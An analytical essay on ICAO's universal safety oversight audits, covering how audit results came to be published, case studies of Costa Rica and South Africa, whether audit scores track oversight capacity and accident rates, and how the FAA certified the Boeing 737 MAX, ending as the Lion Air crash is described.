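By 2002 every member state could read summary reports on a secure website. In 2004, France's representative on the ICAO Council proposed publishing audit reports in full, because a growing number of states had done little about the problems found in their first audits. That year's Assembly told ICAO to give the full final reports to all member states, but not to the public. *Leading a Quest for Transparency* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that in November 2004 ICAO's Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal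 to publicly name 36 states that had made little progress.

Learmount reported in *Flight International* in 2005 that Assad Kotaite, the Council's president, was citing a run of airline crashes as a reason to show every government the others' audit results and progress on corrective action.

In March 2006 Kotaite chaired a conference in Montréal at which ICAO's staff proposed putting the reports on its public website. The African states wanted ICAO to send the reports only to governments, and Latin American states worried about misuse. Six African states, Panama and Cuba spoke against publication, fearing it would hurt their airlines or tourism, FlightGlobal reported. After a break for informal talks, Kotaite offered states two years to improve their oversight before the deadline for publication. He also said that 24 states had already agreed to publish and that an ICAO director was waiting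 in his office for the others to sign.

Within half an hour, states that had just opposed publication were supporting it, and many asked for help paying for improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission then announced that they would support only states that agreed to disclosure, which gave poor countries with weak aviation authorities a strong reason to sign.

About 70 states had consented to publication by the end of the conference, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006). ICAO set a deadline of 23 March 2008 and promised to list any state that missed it. Five days after the deadline, it named six: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. By 16 July, every audited state had consented.

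ICAO also changed the memorandum of understanding that states sign before an audit. By signing the new version, a state agreed to let ICAO publish a chart of the results, which made it harder to accept an audit but refuse publication.

But a chart reveals much less than a report. AeroSafety World (2008) found that by July 2008 the public could download recent results for 28 states. Fourteen had published their final reports, which averaged 152 pages. The other 14 had published only a one-page chart that rated each critical element from 1 to 10. Another 47 states, including Australia, France and the United Kingdom, had agreed to publish only the chart, although those three had released a full summary report from the previous round. The new policy led almost every state to publish something, but some published less than before.

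### What is public today

ICAO's website now shows each state's overall score and its scores by subject, which are more precise than the old ten-point chart. It also shows any significant safety concern that remains unresolved after 90 days. The public does not normally see the auditors' working papers, their draft reports or the detailed findings behind a score, although a state can publish its own report.

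A passenger can therefore learn that Costa Rica scored 39 per cent for personnel licensing, but not which questions it failed. The low score might reflect unsupervised examiners, missing procedures, or both. Other governments can see the details on ICAO's secure website, but journalists and passengers have to rely on the state's explanation.

### Why security audits stay confidential

ICAO also audits how well states protect aviation against attacks, including how they screen passengers and baggage, protect cargo and control access to restricted areas at airports. It discloses much less about these audits, as ICAO explains on its website:

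| | Safety audits | Security audits |
|---|---|---|
| What other governments see | Final reports, including findings and corrective action plans | Two charts, on the state's oversight system and its compliance with the security standards |
| What the public sees | Scores | No results for individual states |
| Serious unresolved concerns | Governments get the details, and the public later gets a general notice | Governments learn that a concern exists, but not the details |

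ICAO's Assembly asked for this limited disclosure in 2007, to balance governments' need to know about unresolved problems against the need to keep sensitive information from the public. It makes sense to disclose less about security audits than about safety audits, because an attacker can exploit a security gap. If ICAO revealed that an airport did not screen checked baggage properly, someone could use that to plant a bomb. A report that a country has too few maintenance inspectors would embarrass the country but be of little use to an attacker. Published details of weaknesses in AI models could also help attackers.

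Since security gaps can be exploited quickly, ICAO also gives states less time to fix serious ones. Once a committee confirms a concern, ICAO notifies the state within 15 days of the meeting that closes the audit. The state then has at most 15 days to act before ICAO tells all member states that the concern exists, compared with 90 days before a safety concern becomes public.

However, confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to respond to problems. Passengers who do not know that an airport has poor screening cannot avoid it, and local newspapers cannot press the government to improve it. Even a foreign government that learns of a serious concern must ask the audited state what is wrong.

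### Arguments about publishing safety results

Other governments have a strong claim to see safety results. Before Chile accepts Colombian pilots' licences, it needs to know how well Colombia oversees aviation. This justifies giving Chilean officials the full report, but not necessarily publishing any of it.

Supporters of publication expected it to pressure governments. Bill Voss, who ran ICAO's Air Navigation Bureau, predicted in 2006 that the two-year deadline would produce "new-found political will" in some states. He also thought secrecy was unfair to states such as Tanzania and Cape Verde, which had made large improvements at little cost and got no public credit. Lawrence Cannon, then Canada's transport minister, acknowledged that most governments had been reluctant to publish and that answering outside criticism took work, but he considered such scrutiny essential to better safety.

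Publishing the results can also help an aviation authority persuade its own government to act. Rosenkrans found that several authorities could not correct deficiencies because a ministry or parliament had not approved the necessary laws, staff or money. A director who has spent years asking for more inspectors can cite a poor public score to support the request.

Passengers have an interest in the results too, since they bear the risk. After an aircraft overran a runway in the Netherlands in 2003, the Dutch authorities recommended that ICAO look into how the public could see audit results. Kotaite argued that openness would increase public confidence in flying. High scores may do so, but a regulator's low score can also make people distrust a good airline.

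The main risk that publication poses to the audit itself is that officials become less candid. An inspector who admits that the authority doesn't carry out its surveillance plan may lower a score that will appear in the national press. Auditors insist on seeing records, which limits what officials can hide, but they could still lose the help of a frank official who would tell them which files to open.

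Governments can also misuse the results. A country might cite a neighbour's low score to justify restricting an airline that competes with its own. Blumenkron argues that using audit results for political or economic purposes would violate the Assembly's 1998 resolution, but ICAO has little power to prevent it. Politicians can also exploit good results at home. When Nigeria's score rose in 2026, its aviation minister credited President Bola Tinubu's policies, according to The Whistler's *ICAO Audit*.

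A public score also gives officials more reason to prepare for the audit instead of improving oversight, for example by writing manuals that copy ICAO's questions. They would do some of this under a confidential system too, because other governments would still see the results.

On balance, publishing the scores seems justified. Most of the objections are about how people use the scores, and if ICAO published nothing, governments and newspapers would probably still argue about the audits based on leaks. The concern about candour is a better reason to keep interviews and working papers confidential than to withhold the final result.

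### Costa Rica rejects a low score

Costa Rica asked ICAO for an audit in 2023, and ICAO scheduled it for 2025, according to a presentation published by ICAO. The country prepared by answering the audit questions itself, checking its answers and holding a simulated audit. But the minister responsible for aviation and the head of the aviation authority both left in April 2024, and the next minister had also left by the time of the audit, according to the country's Consejo Técnico de Aviación Civil, which governs the authority.

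The auditors arrived in Costa Rica in October 2025. In November, before the audit process was complete, a document on ICAO's website gave the country a score of just under 62 per cent. The newspaper La Nación reported in *Costa Rica reprobó evaluación de seguridad aérea de la OACI* that the country had failed.

The transport minister, Efraím Zeledón, responded that the document had appeared by mistake and that ICAO had removed it, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rican Officials Clarify Leaked Air Safety Report as Preliminary and Erroneous* (2025). His ministry stressed that the document was not an official report. The head of the aviation authority said that ICAO had published false information, Q Costa Rica reported.

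The authority made a better argument in a reply published in La Nación, *Costa Rica cumple estándares internacionales de seguridad aérea*. Newspapers had described 75 per cent as ICAO's minimum score, but ICAO's regional director confirmed that there is no minimum. The authority added that the world average was only 70.6 per cent and that the auditors had found no significant safety concern. It then claimed that having no such concern confirmed that Costa Rica met the essential safety standards. This claim goes too far, because even a state with a very low score can have no significant safety concern.

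In May 2026, La Nación reported that ICAO's official results page showed 61.9 per cent, down from 89.7 per cent in 2017. The November result had been preliminary, as the ministry said, but the final score was almost the same. The minister's office told the newspaper that he did not know about the result and could not comment.

Some of the scores for individual areas fell even further:

| Audit area | 2017 (%) | 2025 (%) |
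|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the authority | 100 | 54.5 |
| Legislation | 90.4 | 61.9 |
| Personnel licensing | 91.3 | 39.2 |

The score for organisation fell sharply, but ICAO asks only 13 questions in that area, so a few bad answers can lower it a lot. If 11 of the questions applied to Costa Rica, a score of 54.5 per cent means that it failed five. The fall in licensing is more worrying because that area has about 100 questions, so a few bad answers cannot explain it.

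The size of the overall fall is less certain. La Nación's November article gave the 2017 score as about 76.7 per cent, which would make the drop about 15 points instead of nearly 28. ICAO had also revised its questions between the audits. Either way, Costa Rica's score had fallen well below its earlier level, and the public had been looking at an old score for years. The FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2 in 2019 and returned it to Category 1 in 2021.

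In September 2025, weeks before the auditors arrived, the authority issued a directive that changed the rules for pilots' licences and medical certificates. An anonymous complainant argued that the change required a presidential decree and that the authority had used the directive to look compliant for the audit, according to La Nación's *Denuncia cuestiona uso indebido de directriz en Aviación Civil para modificar reglamento*. ICAO had told states about the new requirements in April 2024, so the authority had more than a year to adopt them properly.

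The aviation council had not ruled on the complaint when the newspaper reported it. Countries often update their rules before an audit, and the directive may have been a legitimate but late attempt to meet the standard. The authority scored 39 per cent on licensing, so if it issued the directive to impress the auditors, it seems not to have succeeded.

### South Africa advertises a high score

South Africa was much more willing to discuss a preliminary result. After a 2023 audit, the head of its aviation authority, Poppy Khoza, announced a score of 92 per cent and said, "We now rank among the best in the world" (HeraldLIVE's *'We now rank among the best in the world'* (2023)). The final score was 91.23 per cent.

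In 2026 an ICAO validation mission gave South Africa a preliminary score of 95.12 per cent, and Business Day reported that the country ranked eighth in the world. A spokesperson for its aviation authority said the result would reassure airlines, investors and passengers, according to The Citizen's *SA cemented as Africa's number one aviation hub after ICAO safety milestone*. By October the score was 94.99 per cent and the authority was claiming seventh place, The Citizen's *SA aviation deaths up despite safety oversight rank* reported.

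South Africa had thus risen one place even though its score fell by 0.13 points. If both rankings were correct, another state must have dropped below it. One question is worth roughly 0.13 points, so a state's place near the top of the table can depend on its result on a single question.

Anyone can make such a ranking by sorting the published scores, but South Africa's score comes from a validation mission and is not strictly comparable with one from a full audit. If no other marks changed, the rise from 91.23 to 94.99 per cent means South Africa closed about 43 per cent of its remaining findings. This is a solid achievement, and announcing it would have been more informative than announcing seventh place.

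The ranking also leaves out important problems. In April the authority still controlled the investigation of aircraft accidents, even though investigators may need to criticise it, according to The Citizen's *SA flying on wing and a prayer*. One of the authority's own aircraft crashed in 2020, killing three employees. Ethiopian investigators later concluded that the aircraft had been poorly maintained and had no valid certificate of airworthiness. The authority disputed their report. In October the government published legal amendments to make accident investigation independent.

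Khoza announced the seventh-place ranking and also reported that deaths in general aviation, which includes private flying and flight training, had risen from seven to 24 in a year. Scheduled airlines had gone nearly 40 years without a fatal accident. A reader who saw only the ranking would not expect the rise in deaths, though one bad year in general aviation does not show that the audit score is wrong.

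Other countries and the media treat scores in the same way. Briefly News' *We're the Best* reported on a social media post in August that celebrated South Africa's place "ahead of the USA". Despite its headline, FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* reported that Fiji had scored 76.25 per cent and ranked 11th of 37 in its region. ICAO probably encourages such comparisons to some extent. Its Council recognised Fiji for improving its score, and an interviewee in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2023) called South Africa's authority one of the leading ones in the world.

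### Whether disclosure changes what states do

Blumenkron compared how states were cooperating with ICAO's audits in March 2006 and in July 2008. In between, ICAO had obtained consent to publish results and had begun to apply its procedure for reporting persistent failures to the Council and other states. The number of states with outstanding problems fell by about two-thirds:

| Problem | March 2006 | July 2008 |
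|---|---|---|
| ICAO had not audited the state | 7 | 4 |
| The state had not submitted a corrective action plan | 7 | 1 |
| ICAO had not made a follow-up visit | 8 | 4 |
| ICAO had not visited for other reasons, such as a lack of aviation activity | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 9 |

Of the 17 states that left the list, ICAO had audited 15 and scheduled audits of the other two. Blumenkron calls this an enormous improvement and links it to the reporting procedure.

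The comparison has no control group, so it cannot show how much of the change was caused by disclosure. ICAO had started a new round of audits in 2005 and planned to visit every state by 2010, so many of these states would have left the list anyway. It audited Solomon Islands on 4 April 2006, two weeks after the Montréal conference, and had presumably arranged the visit before the conference. Djibouti and Swaziland asked for help and received it before their audits. The figures also measure whether states cooperated with ICAO, not whether they inspected airlines better afterwards.

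Nigeria provides more direct evidence that a score can influence a government. Its aviation minister said he set up a committee on the audit because he was unhappy with the 70 per cent score from 2023, and that he led the committee for more than two years. But he would have known the score even if ICAO had kept it confidential, so it is harder to tell whether publication added to the pressure.

Worldwide scores do not settle the matter either. The average rose by about six points between 2014 and 2024, but ICAO was already publishing results throughout that period. Many states' scores, including Costa Rica's, fell even though they were public.

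ICAO's security audits could be a better comparison, since they cover the same governments but have no public scores. If states corrected safety deficiencies faster than security deficiencies of similar difficulty, that would be some evidence that publishing results helps. Outside researchers cannot easily make this comparison, because the security results are confidential.

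## Testing whether the score measures safety oversight

ICAO has described its score in several ways. Its *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2019 to 2021, calls the score "an indication" of a state's capability for safety oversight, while the report on the following three years calls it "a measure" of that capability. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) goes further by calling oversight capability, as measured by the audits, "a proactive indicator of safety performance".

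These descriptions contain three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the score | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It records which requirements a state meets | Two teams that audit the same authority at the same time give it nearly the same marks |
| It measures the state's capacity to oversee aviation | Authorities with high scores find and correct more of their airlines' problems than authorities with low scores |
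| It predicts accidents | States with high scores go on to have fewer accidents per flight than similar states with low scores |

A state can become safer without getting better at oversight. The expert group that reviewed the programme for ICAO noticed that some states, when they learned of a possible significant safety concern, revoked the approvals of the airlines involved. This removed the immediate danger, but the danger could return if the authority later certified new airlines, because it was no better at its job than before.

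### How much scores move between audits

ICAO's comparison of repeated audits is the nearest thing to a test of whether the marks are reliable. Of the 89 cases that ICAO compared between 2014 and 2024, 50 were rises averaging 20.76 points and 39 were falls averaging 15.34. The net change was:

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 = (1,038.00 − 598.26) ÷ 89 = +4.94 points

The rises and falls largely cancel out in this figure. If the direction is ignored, the average change was (1,038.00 + 598.26) ÷ 89, or 18.4 points. ICAO's chart shows how the cases were spread:

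| Size of change (points) | Scores that fell | Scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 to 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 to 14 | 3 | 6 |
| 15 to 34 | 19 | 15 |
| 35 to 50 | 2 | 7 |
| 50 or more | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 50 |

Of the 89 scores, 47 changed by at least 15 points, and only 16 stayed within four points of their earlier value. For a state with 700 applicable questions, a 15-point change means a net change of 105 marks.

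ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit, and takes this as a sign that the programme has a positive effect. The evidence for that is rather weak. Four states gained 50 points or more, and without them the average gain would be at most 2.8 points. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, 50 or more out of 89 would rise about one time in seven. Low scores also tend to rise in a repeat audit, because some of them were low partly through harsh marking or missing files. ICAO prefers to audit states that look risky, so this effect may account for some of the gain.

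The large changes in score need explaining whether or not the net gain is real. Some must reflect real changes at the authorities, since years can pass between audits and an authority can hire many new inspectors or lose many to the airlines in that time. The 89 cases probably also include more upheaval than a random sample would, because ICAO tends to return to states after a big change.

Differences between auditors probably explain less. Suppose 200 of a state's 700 questions require judgement, such as whether six inspectors are enough, and two teams disagree on a tenth of them. Even if the same team were stricter every time, the score would differ by only 2.9 points. For differences between auditors alone to produce a 15-point gap, the teams would have to disagree in the same direction on more than half of those 200 questions. ICAO responds to concerns about consistency by saying that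 its standard questions ensure "transparency, quality, consistency, reliability and fairness". Standard questions ensure that every team asks the same thing, but two teams can still mark the same answer differently. Having both teams examine the same files separately would show how often they do.

A score can also change because the audit changed. The experts expected their cuts to the question list to raise some states' scores and lower others'. ICAO recalculates old scores when it revises the list, which corrects for deleted questions but not for new ones, because it has no earlier marks for them. ICAO also suspended visits from March 2020 to November 2021 because of the pandemic and carried out audits online, where auditors probably find it harder to spot-check files. Since many earlier audits covered only some of the eight areas, parts of an old score may be much older than the rest.

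States also prepare for audits, and that preparation may fade once the auditors have left. The expert group counted 46 audits from 2013 to 2017, including two of states that ICAO had never audited before. Of the 44 repeat audits, 27 (61 per cent) lowered the state's score and 17 raised it. In ICAO's figures for 2014 to 2024, the share that lowered the score was 44 per cent.

Part of the difference may come from the choice of baseline. Suppose an audit gives a state 60 per cent, a validation mission then raises this to 80, and the next audit gives it 72. The state has gained 12 points since its previous audit but lost eight from the score it held just before the new one. The experts seem to have compared each audit with the score the state held at the time. ICAO does not make clear which comparison it used for the later figures. If it compared each audit with the previous one, many of the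 rises would include corrections that validation missions had already confirmed, and states' published scores would have fallen more often than its figures suggest.

The expert group proposed an inexpensive check. ICAO staff already in a region could spend a day or two at an authority, re-examining a few questions it had passed before. If they chose the questions at random and gave little notice, the results would show how quickly passes lapse. If 10 of 50 re-examined passes had lapsed, a published score of 80 per cent could be as much as 16 points too high.

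On present evidence, a recent audit can probably distinguish a state scoring 50 per cent from one scoring 90, but it is doubtful whether it can distinguish 78 from 82. An eight-year-old score should carry a wide margin of error.

### Equal weights and misleading averages

The total score might be a poor measure of capacity even if every mark were correct. All questions count equally, but the experts pointed out that some affect operational risk more than others, and that documentation affects it less directly than some other subjects do.

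A state that failed all 13 questions on the organisation of the authority would lose only 1.9 points if 700 questions applied to it. It would probably lose marks elsewhere too, because ICAO also asks about staff in areas such as aerodromes. Still, serious problems at the top of an authority can have very little effect on the overall score.

A deeper problem is that the score adds up answers to separate questions, although the parts of oversight depend on one another. Suppose a state meets every requirement except those for the eighth element, getting known problems fixed, which accounts for 40 of its 700 questions. Its inspectors are well trained, visit every airline on schedule and write accurate reports, but nobody acts on them. The state fails all 40 questions and passes the other 660, so it scores 94.3 per cent. Yet much of the benefit of those inspections to passengers depends on fixing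 the problems they find.

ICAO responds to both criticisms by showing the priority score and the implementation score (elements 6 to 8 only) beside the overall score. These are improvements, but they do not entirely solve the problem. If elements 6 to 8 contain 350 questions, the state in the example still gets an implementation score of 88.6 per cent. A minister would have to look at the separate result for element 8, which is zero, to see what was wrong.

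The example is extreme, but states on average score 21 points lower for resolving safety issues than for legislation. An overall score will therefore often make a state look better at resolving safety issues than it is.

ICAO could give the questions different weights, but it would need to know how much each deficiency adds to the risk of an accident, and nobody has the data to estimate that for hundreds of questions. Experts could set the weights by judgement, which is how they already choose the priority questions, but every government would then have a reason to argue for heavier weights on whatever it did well. Equal weights are crude, but they are easy to understand and hard to manipulate. The experts who chose the priority questions still considered the full set essential for a comprehensive assessment.

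Another weakness of worldwide and regional averages is that they give every state equal weight, however many flights it has. In 2010, according to ICAO, Africa had 53 of the organisation's 190 members but 3 per cent of scheduled departures, while the United States and Canada together had 35 per cent. Since ICAO found that scores tend to rise with traffic, an average weighted by flights would be higher than the published one.

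Which average is better depends on the question. An average by state shows how many governments are meeting their obligations, which is reasonable for an organisation of governments to measure. An average by flight would better reflect the oversight behind a typical passenger's journey, but high scores from a few large authorities could mask dozens of failing ones. The experts' proposal to judge each state's score against its traffic would address the same weakness for individual states.

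A more direct test of capacity would compare ICAO's results with the FAA's ratings of some 80 countries. The FAA put Costa Rica in Category 2 in 2019, two years after the country did well in its ICAO audit. One disagreement proves little, since the country's aviation authority may have got worse in between and a single deficiency is enough for Category 2. It would be more useful to compare the results for all the countries that both organisations have assessed, although some of the agreement would arise because the two share information.

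### Whether the audits reduced accidents

ICAO supports its case for the programme with a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the actual number each year, which has fallen over the period. The other shows how many there would have been, given each year's traffic, at the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, before the audits took effect. This second line rises as traffic grows, and in recent years it is far above the actual number.

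Choosing the lowest rate was cautious, because the average rate would have produced a larger gap. But the projection assumes that, without the audits, the rate would never have improved again after 1999.

This assumption can greatly affect the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose airlines made 20 million flights in 1999, with one fatal accident per million, and 25 years later made 40 million flights, with ten fatal accidents. At the 1999 rate they would have had 40, so 30 accidents seem to have been avoided. But if the rate had already been falling by 3 per cent a year and would have kept falling at that pace without audits, there would have been about 19 accidents, and only about nine would have been avoided. ICAO says that accidents were becoming more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s, but traffic was also growing, so the rate per flight may still have been falling.

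Many other things improved after 1999. Airlines replaced old aircraft with ones that had better systems for warning pilots about terrain and other traffic, and pilots trained in more realistic simulators. ICAO also adopted a global safety plan in 1997 and helped set up regional programmes in which neighbouring countries shared experts, training and regulations. The first programme that ICAO describes began in South Asia in 1998, followed by others in South-East Asia and the former Soviet Union in 2001 and in North Asia in 2003. Airbus and Boeing helped pay for these programmes.

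The airlines' trade association, IATA, has made a similar claim for its own audits. When deaths in air accidents fell from 786 in 2010 to 486 in 2011, its director general, Tony Tyler, said it was "quite clear from the industry's performance" that standards like those in its airline audit improve safety (Air Cargo Next, 2012). However, ICAO (2012) found that the number of deaths was too volatile to establish a downward trend, though it called 2011 one of the safest years of the decade for loss of life.

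ICAO partly concedes the point about its own chart. It attributes the improvement to the audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology and other oversight measures. Some of these factors are hard to separate from the audits. If a poor audit result led a government to ask for help, and the help led to better inspections, the audit and the help both deserve some credit.

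The choice of accident figures matters as well. ICAO's rate for all accidents on scheduled flights, fatal or not, barely changed during the second round of audits. It was 4.2 accidents per million departures in 2005 and 4.0 in 2010. It never fell below 3.9 in those years and peaked at 4.6 in 2008.

Fredericks (2011) reported ICAO's conclusion that the global accident rate had been essentially unchanged for ten years, most of the time since mandatory audits began. By the end of 2010, ICAO had audited states that accounted for 99 per cent of air traffic.

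ICAO's *Current Status of Implementation of the Safety Critical Elements of Safety Oversight* (2008), a paper for a meeting of African and Indian Ocean states, compares the rates of fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 1998–2002 and 2003–2007. The worldwide rate fell from 0.8 to 0.5 per million departures. In Africa, where the audits found some of the weakest oversight, the rate fell proportionally less, from 4.8 to 4.5.

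A flat or falling accident rate does not show whether the audits worked, because the rate also depends on where traffic is growing. In 2010, for example, departures grew by 13 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean and by 10.6 per cent in Asia, while they fell slightly in North America. If traffic was shifting towards countries with weaker oversight, the world rate might have risen without the audits. To estimate the audits' effect, a researcher could compare states that ICAO audited early in a round with similar states that it audited years later. This comparison would be imperfect, because states still waiting knew an audit was coming and could prepare for it.

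### Scores and accident rates

Several studies have instead asked whether states with better audit results have fewer accidents. ICAO did this in 2007 with the first 53 audits under its comprehensive system, which it had carried out between April 2005 and May 2007. It tested each critical element separately for a linear relationship with accident rates:

| Relationship with accident rates | Critical elements |
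|---|---|
| Very strong | Resolution of safety issues (8), licensing and certification (6), state system and functions (3), surveillance (7) |
| Medium | Operating regulations (2), technical guidance (5), qualified technical personnel (4) |
| Weak | Primary aviation legislation (1) |

The top group includes all three elements that concern what an authority does in practice. Its fourth element, state system and functions, covers whether the authority has enough money and staff. Legislation, on which states score highest, had the weakest relationship. One would expect this if inspections and enforcement, rather than laws alone, prevent accidents.

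But the study is weaker evidence than "very strong" suggests. ICAO described the results only in words, so readers can't tell how many fewer accidents go with a score ten points higher. It also did not mention adjusting for wealth, traffic or the age of the aircraft. The African states it had audited lacked more than half of what it required in seven of the eight elements, and Africa's fatal accident rate was about nine times the world average. Many of these states also had less money for airports, radar and new aircraft, which could raise the accident rate however good the regulator was.

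Testing the elements one at a time can also mislead, because an authority without money will probably do badly at licensing, surveillance and enforcement together. All three will then appear related to accidents even if only one of them matters. ICAO nevertheless recommended that African states give priority to the four elements in the top group. That was sensible advice, but mainly because an authority plainly needs to inspect airlines and correct the problems it finds.

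Spence's 2013 master's thesis at Purdue University, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as states' compliance with ICAO's standards rose. The relationship was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) followed this up with a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that are usually zero and occasionally very large, such as deaths in air accidents. Compliance was again related to fatalities, as were GDP and population.

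These results make it less likely that national wealth alone explains the link, but they do not rule out other explanations, such as mountainous terrain, bad weather, war or old aircraft. The abstracts of both studies report a relationship but not its size, and a government cannot work out from statistical significance alone how many lives a better score might save. When ICAO later referred to its own work, it likewise said only that scores had been "shown to correlate" with accident rates at a conference in 2010.

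Changes over time would be a tougher test than comparisons between countries, because a country's terrain stays the same. Between 2014 and 2024, average scores in ICAO's Eastern and Southern African region rose for all eight elements, by 13 to 29 points. In its region for North America, Central America and the Caribbean, scores fell for five of the eight, including surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. If the score predicts accidents, the African region's accident rate should have improved more than newer aircraft and other causes would explain. Researchers would have to compare whole regions or large groups of states, because most states have too few accidents to compare individually.

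### Rare accidents and accidents abroad

At the 2010 world rate of 4.0 accidents per million departures, a country whose airlines make 20,000 flights a year would have an accident every 12 or 13 years and a fatal accident about once in 80 years. If its accident rate were twice the average, it would have a 45 per cent chance of going five years without an accident, compared with 67 per cent at the average rate. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence of how well a country's aviation authority oversees safety.

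A single accident would mislead in the other direction, raising this country's rate for that year from zero to 50 per million, more than 12 times the world average. ICAO acknowledges that rates are volatile where traffic is light and says they need to be supplemented with other data. It has used audit results for this purpose, along with economic indicators, traffic growth and the share of flights that foreign airlines operate. This is reasonable for deciding where to look for danger, but it cannot validate the score. ICAO cannot check a small state's score against its accidents if it uses the score because those accidents are too rare to judge the state by.

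Smaller failures would provide more data than crashes, because inspectors at foreign airports find worn tyres, missing documents and badly secured cargo far more often than aircraft crash. If airlines from high-scoring states had fewer of these defects per inspection, after allowing for the age of their fleets, that would be useful evidence about both capacity and risk. It would reveal little, however, about control towers or accident investigators.

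When an aircraft crashes abroad, a study has to choose which state's score to compare the accident with. Colombia oversaw Avianca, the airline whose aircraft crashed on Long Island in 1990, but the United States controlled the airspace. Assigning that crash to Colombia would test Colombian oversight of pilots and airlines, while assigning it to the United States would test American oversight of air traffic control.

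The overall score mixes these responsibilities. In the 2020 edition, 405 of the 790 questions concern personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, which mostly affect a country's own airlines and pilots wherever they fly. Another 265 concern air navigation and aerodromes, which affect every airline that arrives. Another 84 concern accident investigation, which can prevent accidents only if someone learns from earlier ones. A careful study would match each group of questions with the accidents that the activities it covers could plausibly influence, but this would leave even fewer accidents to analyze.

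Some accidents also involve the country that certified the aircraft's design. The United States certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but the two crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, to airlines from those countries. A study that sorted accidents by airline or location would count neither against the United States.

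## The Boeing 737 MAX and the high score of the United States

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the design, and the United States had an ICAO score above 90 per cent. If auditing regulators works, one might expect an audit to have given some warning that the FAA was not checking Boeing properly.

### The audit behind the American score

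ICAO audited the United States in late 2007. The country scored 91 out of 100, against a global average of 56, and the FAA's acting head, Robert Sturgell, said the audit "validates our systems approach to safety", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008).

The score was still high in November 2018, two weeks after the first crash. *United States of America* (Jordan, Chong and Moebius, 2018) reported 92.17 per cent from one ICAO database and 91.79 per cent from another. But ICAO had not audited the country since 2007. The next audit took place from 10 to 24 July 2024, nearly 17 years after the first, according to ICAO's *USOAP Audit of the United States*, a set of slides by American officials. ICAO had meanwhile changed the 2007 score from 91.13 to 90.9 per cent.

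ICAO's auditors had therefore left before the FAA gave Boeing a new, broader form of delegated authority in 2009, before Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, and almost a decade before the FAA certified it in March 2017.

The airworthiness score would be more relevant than the overall one, but ICAO's public viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, shows only a state's latest results. The American figure now reflects the 2024 audit, so it does not show how the FAA scored on airworthiness before the crashes.

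### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose up further. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

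The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It also needed a second signal, from instruments that measure how hard the aircraft is manoeuvring. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the second signal, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. If the pilots used the switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS could activate again five seconds after they stopped.

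Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disclosed this result in its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and found that Boeing had not told the FAA about it.

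### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. According to the House committee, Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, not a new function.

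In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who made that decision did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds. According to a 2020 timeline of the certification by the US transport department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they did not.

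In January 2021 Boeing agreed with the Justice Department to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury later acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud, so how much individuals were to blame is still disputed.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

For decades, the FAA has let manufacturers' employees approve some designs and tests on its behalf, because it could not employ enough specialists to check everything itself. Under the arrangement the FAA adopted for Boeing in 2009, called organization designation authorization, Boeing manages a unit of its own employees who do this work. They represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides on their careers.

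By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to this unit, up from 28 of 87 early in the project, according to the inspector general's timeline. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the FAA had also handed over approval of MCAS. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

Some people had warned about this. In October 2015 the inspector general published *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process for Organization Designation Authorization*. *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, a 2017 report that appeared on Ralph Nader's website in 2019, argued that past workloads did not support the FAA's reasons for reorganising its certification work and delegating more of it.

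Congress pushed in the other direction. It passed a law encouraging further delegation in October 2018, 24 days before the first crash.

### The crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found failings in maintenance and in how the crew handled the emergency, but they also counted the design and certification of MCAS among the causes.

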